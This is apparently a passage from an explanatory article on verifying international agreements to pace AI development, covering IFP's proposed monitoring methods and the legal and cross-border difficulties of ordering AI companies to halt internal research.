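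IFP describes several ways to verify an agreement without exposing commercial secrets. Devices in a data centre could record how much power it draws, which gives clues about whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Secure mechanisms inside the chips could confirm certain facts about how they are used. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether a company had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

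Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of computing jobs to check that a company had described them honestly. If they checked 2% of the jobs and the company ran 100 forbidden ones, they would have an 87% chance of selecting at least one. But the sample can't include jobs run at a data centre the inspectors don't know about. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to look for undeclared sites, using sources such as satellite images and chip sales records.

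None of this technology is mature, and some optimistic estimates put the number of people working on it worldwide at barely 50. IFP wants a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to build prototypes and lend researchers hardware, since a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also proposes a competition in which teams make mock agreements about how they will use their computers, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This seems like a good way to find weaknesses before a real agreement depends on the technology.

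If pacing becomes urgent in 2027, governments will probably have to rely on cruder methods, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. These are easier to check, but they would also interrupt harmless uses of the same chips. IFP warns that without better verification, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. Companies and governments that want to avoid a complete stop therefore have a particular reason to fund verification now.

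### What the law would have to deal with

The incidents of 2026 don't show what happens when a government orders an AI company to stop internal research and the company disagrees. The company might dispute the evidence, ask for a hearing, or argue that the order covers the wrong experiments. Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether the company had stopped using a model to design its successor, whereas they could easily see whether customers still had access to Fable and Mythos after the US government made Anthropic suspend them in June.

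Officials would also need enough evidence to satisfy a court, which takes longer to gather than enough to convince a worried chief executive. OpenAI said it spent four weeks establishing the facts about a single incident in its own systems. A government investigating from outside would probably need longer unless it already had access to the company's records. The law could shorten the investigation by requiring companies to preserve and hand over specified records as soon as they detect an incident, before anyone has decided what it means.

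Most governments also face the problem that the leading companies are in another country. Australia could take its own portal offline, demand explanations and consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime, but it could not supervise the company's training in San Francisco. It now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Such a law could make prompt notification a condition of selling AI in Australia, but control over research would still depend largely on the US and, for Chinese companies, on China.

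A government could find many of the delays by rehearsing an emergency before a real one happens. It could ask a company to send a mock report at an unannounced time, then measure how long it took to get a decision from someone with the power to act. In Australia, such an exercise would probably have exposed the inbox that staff checked once a day.
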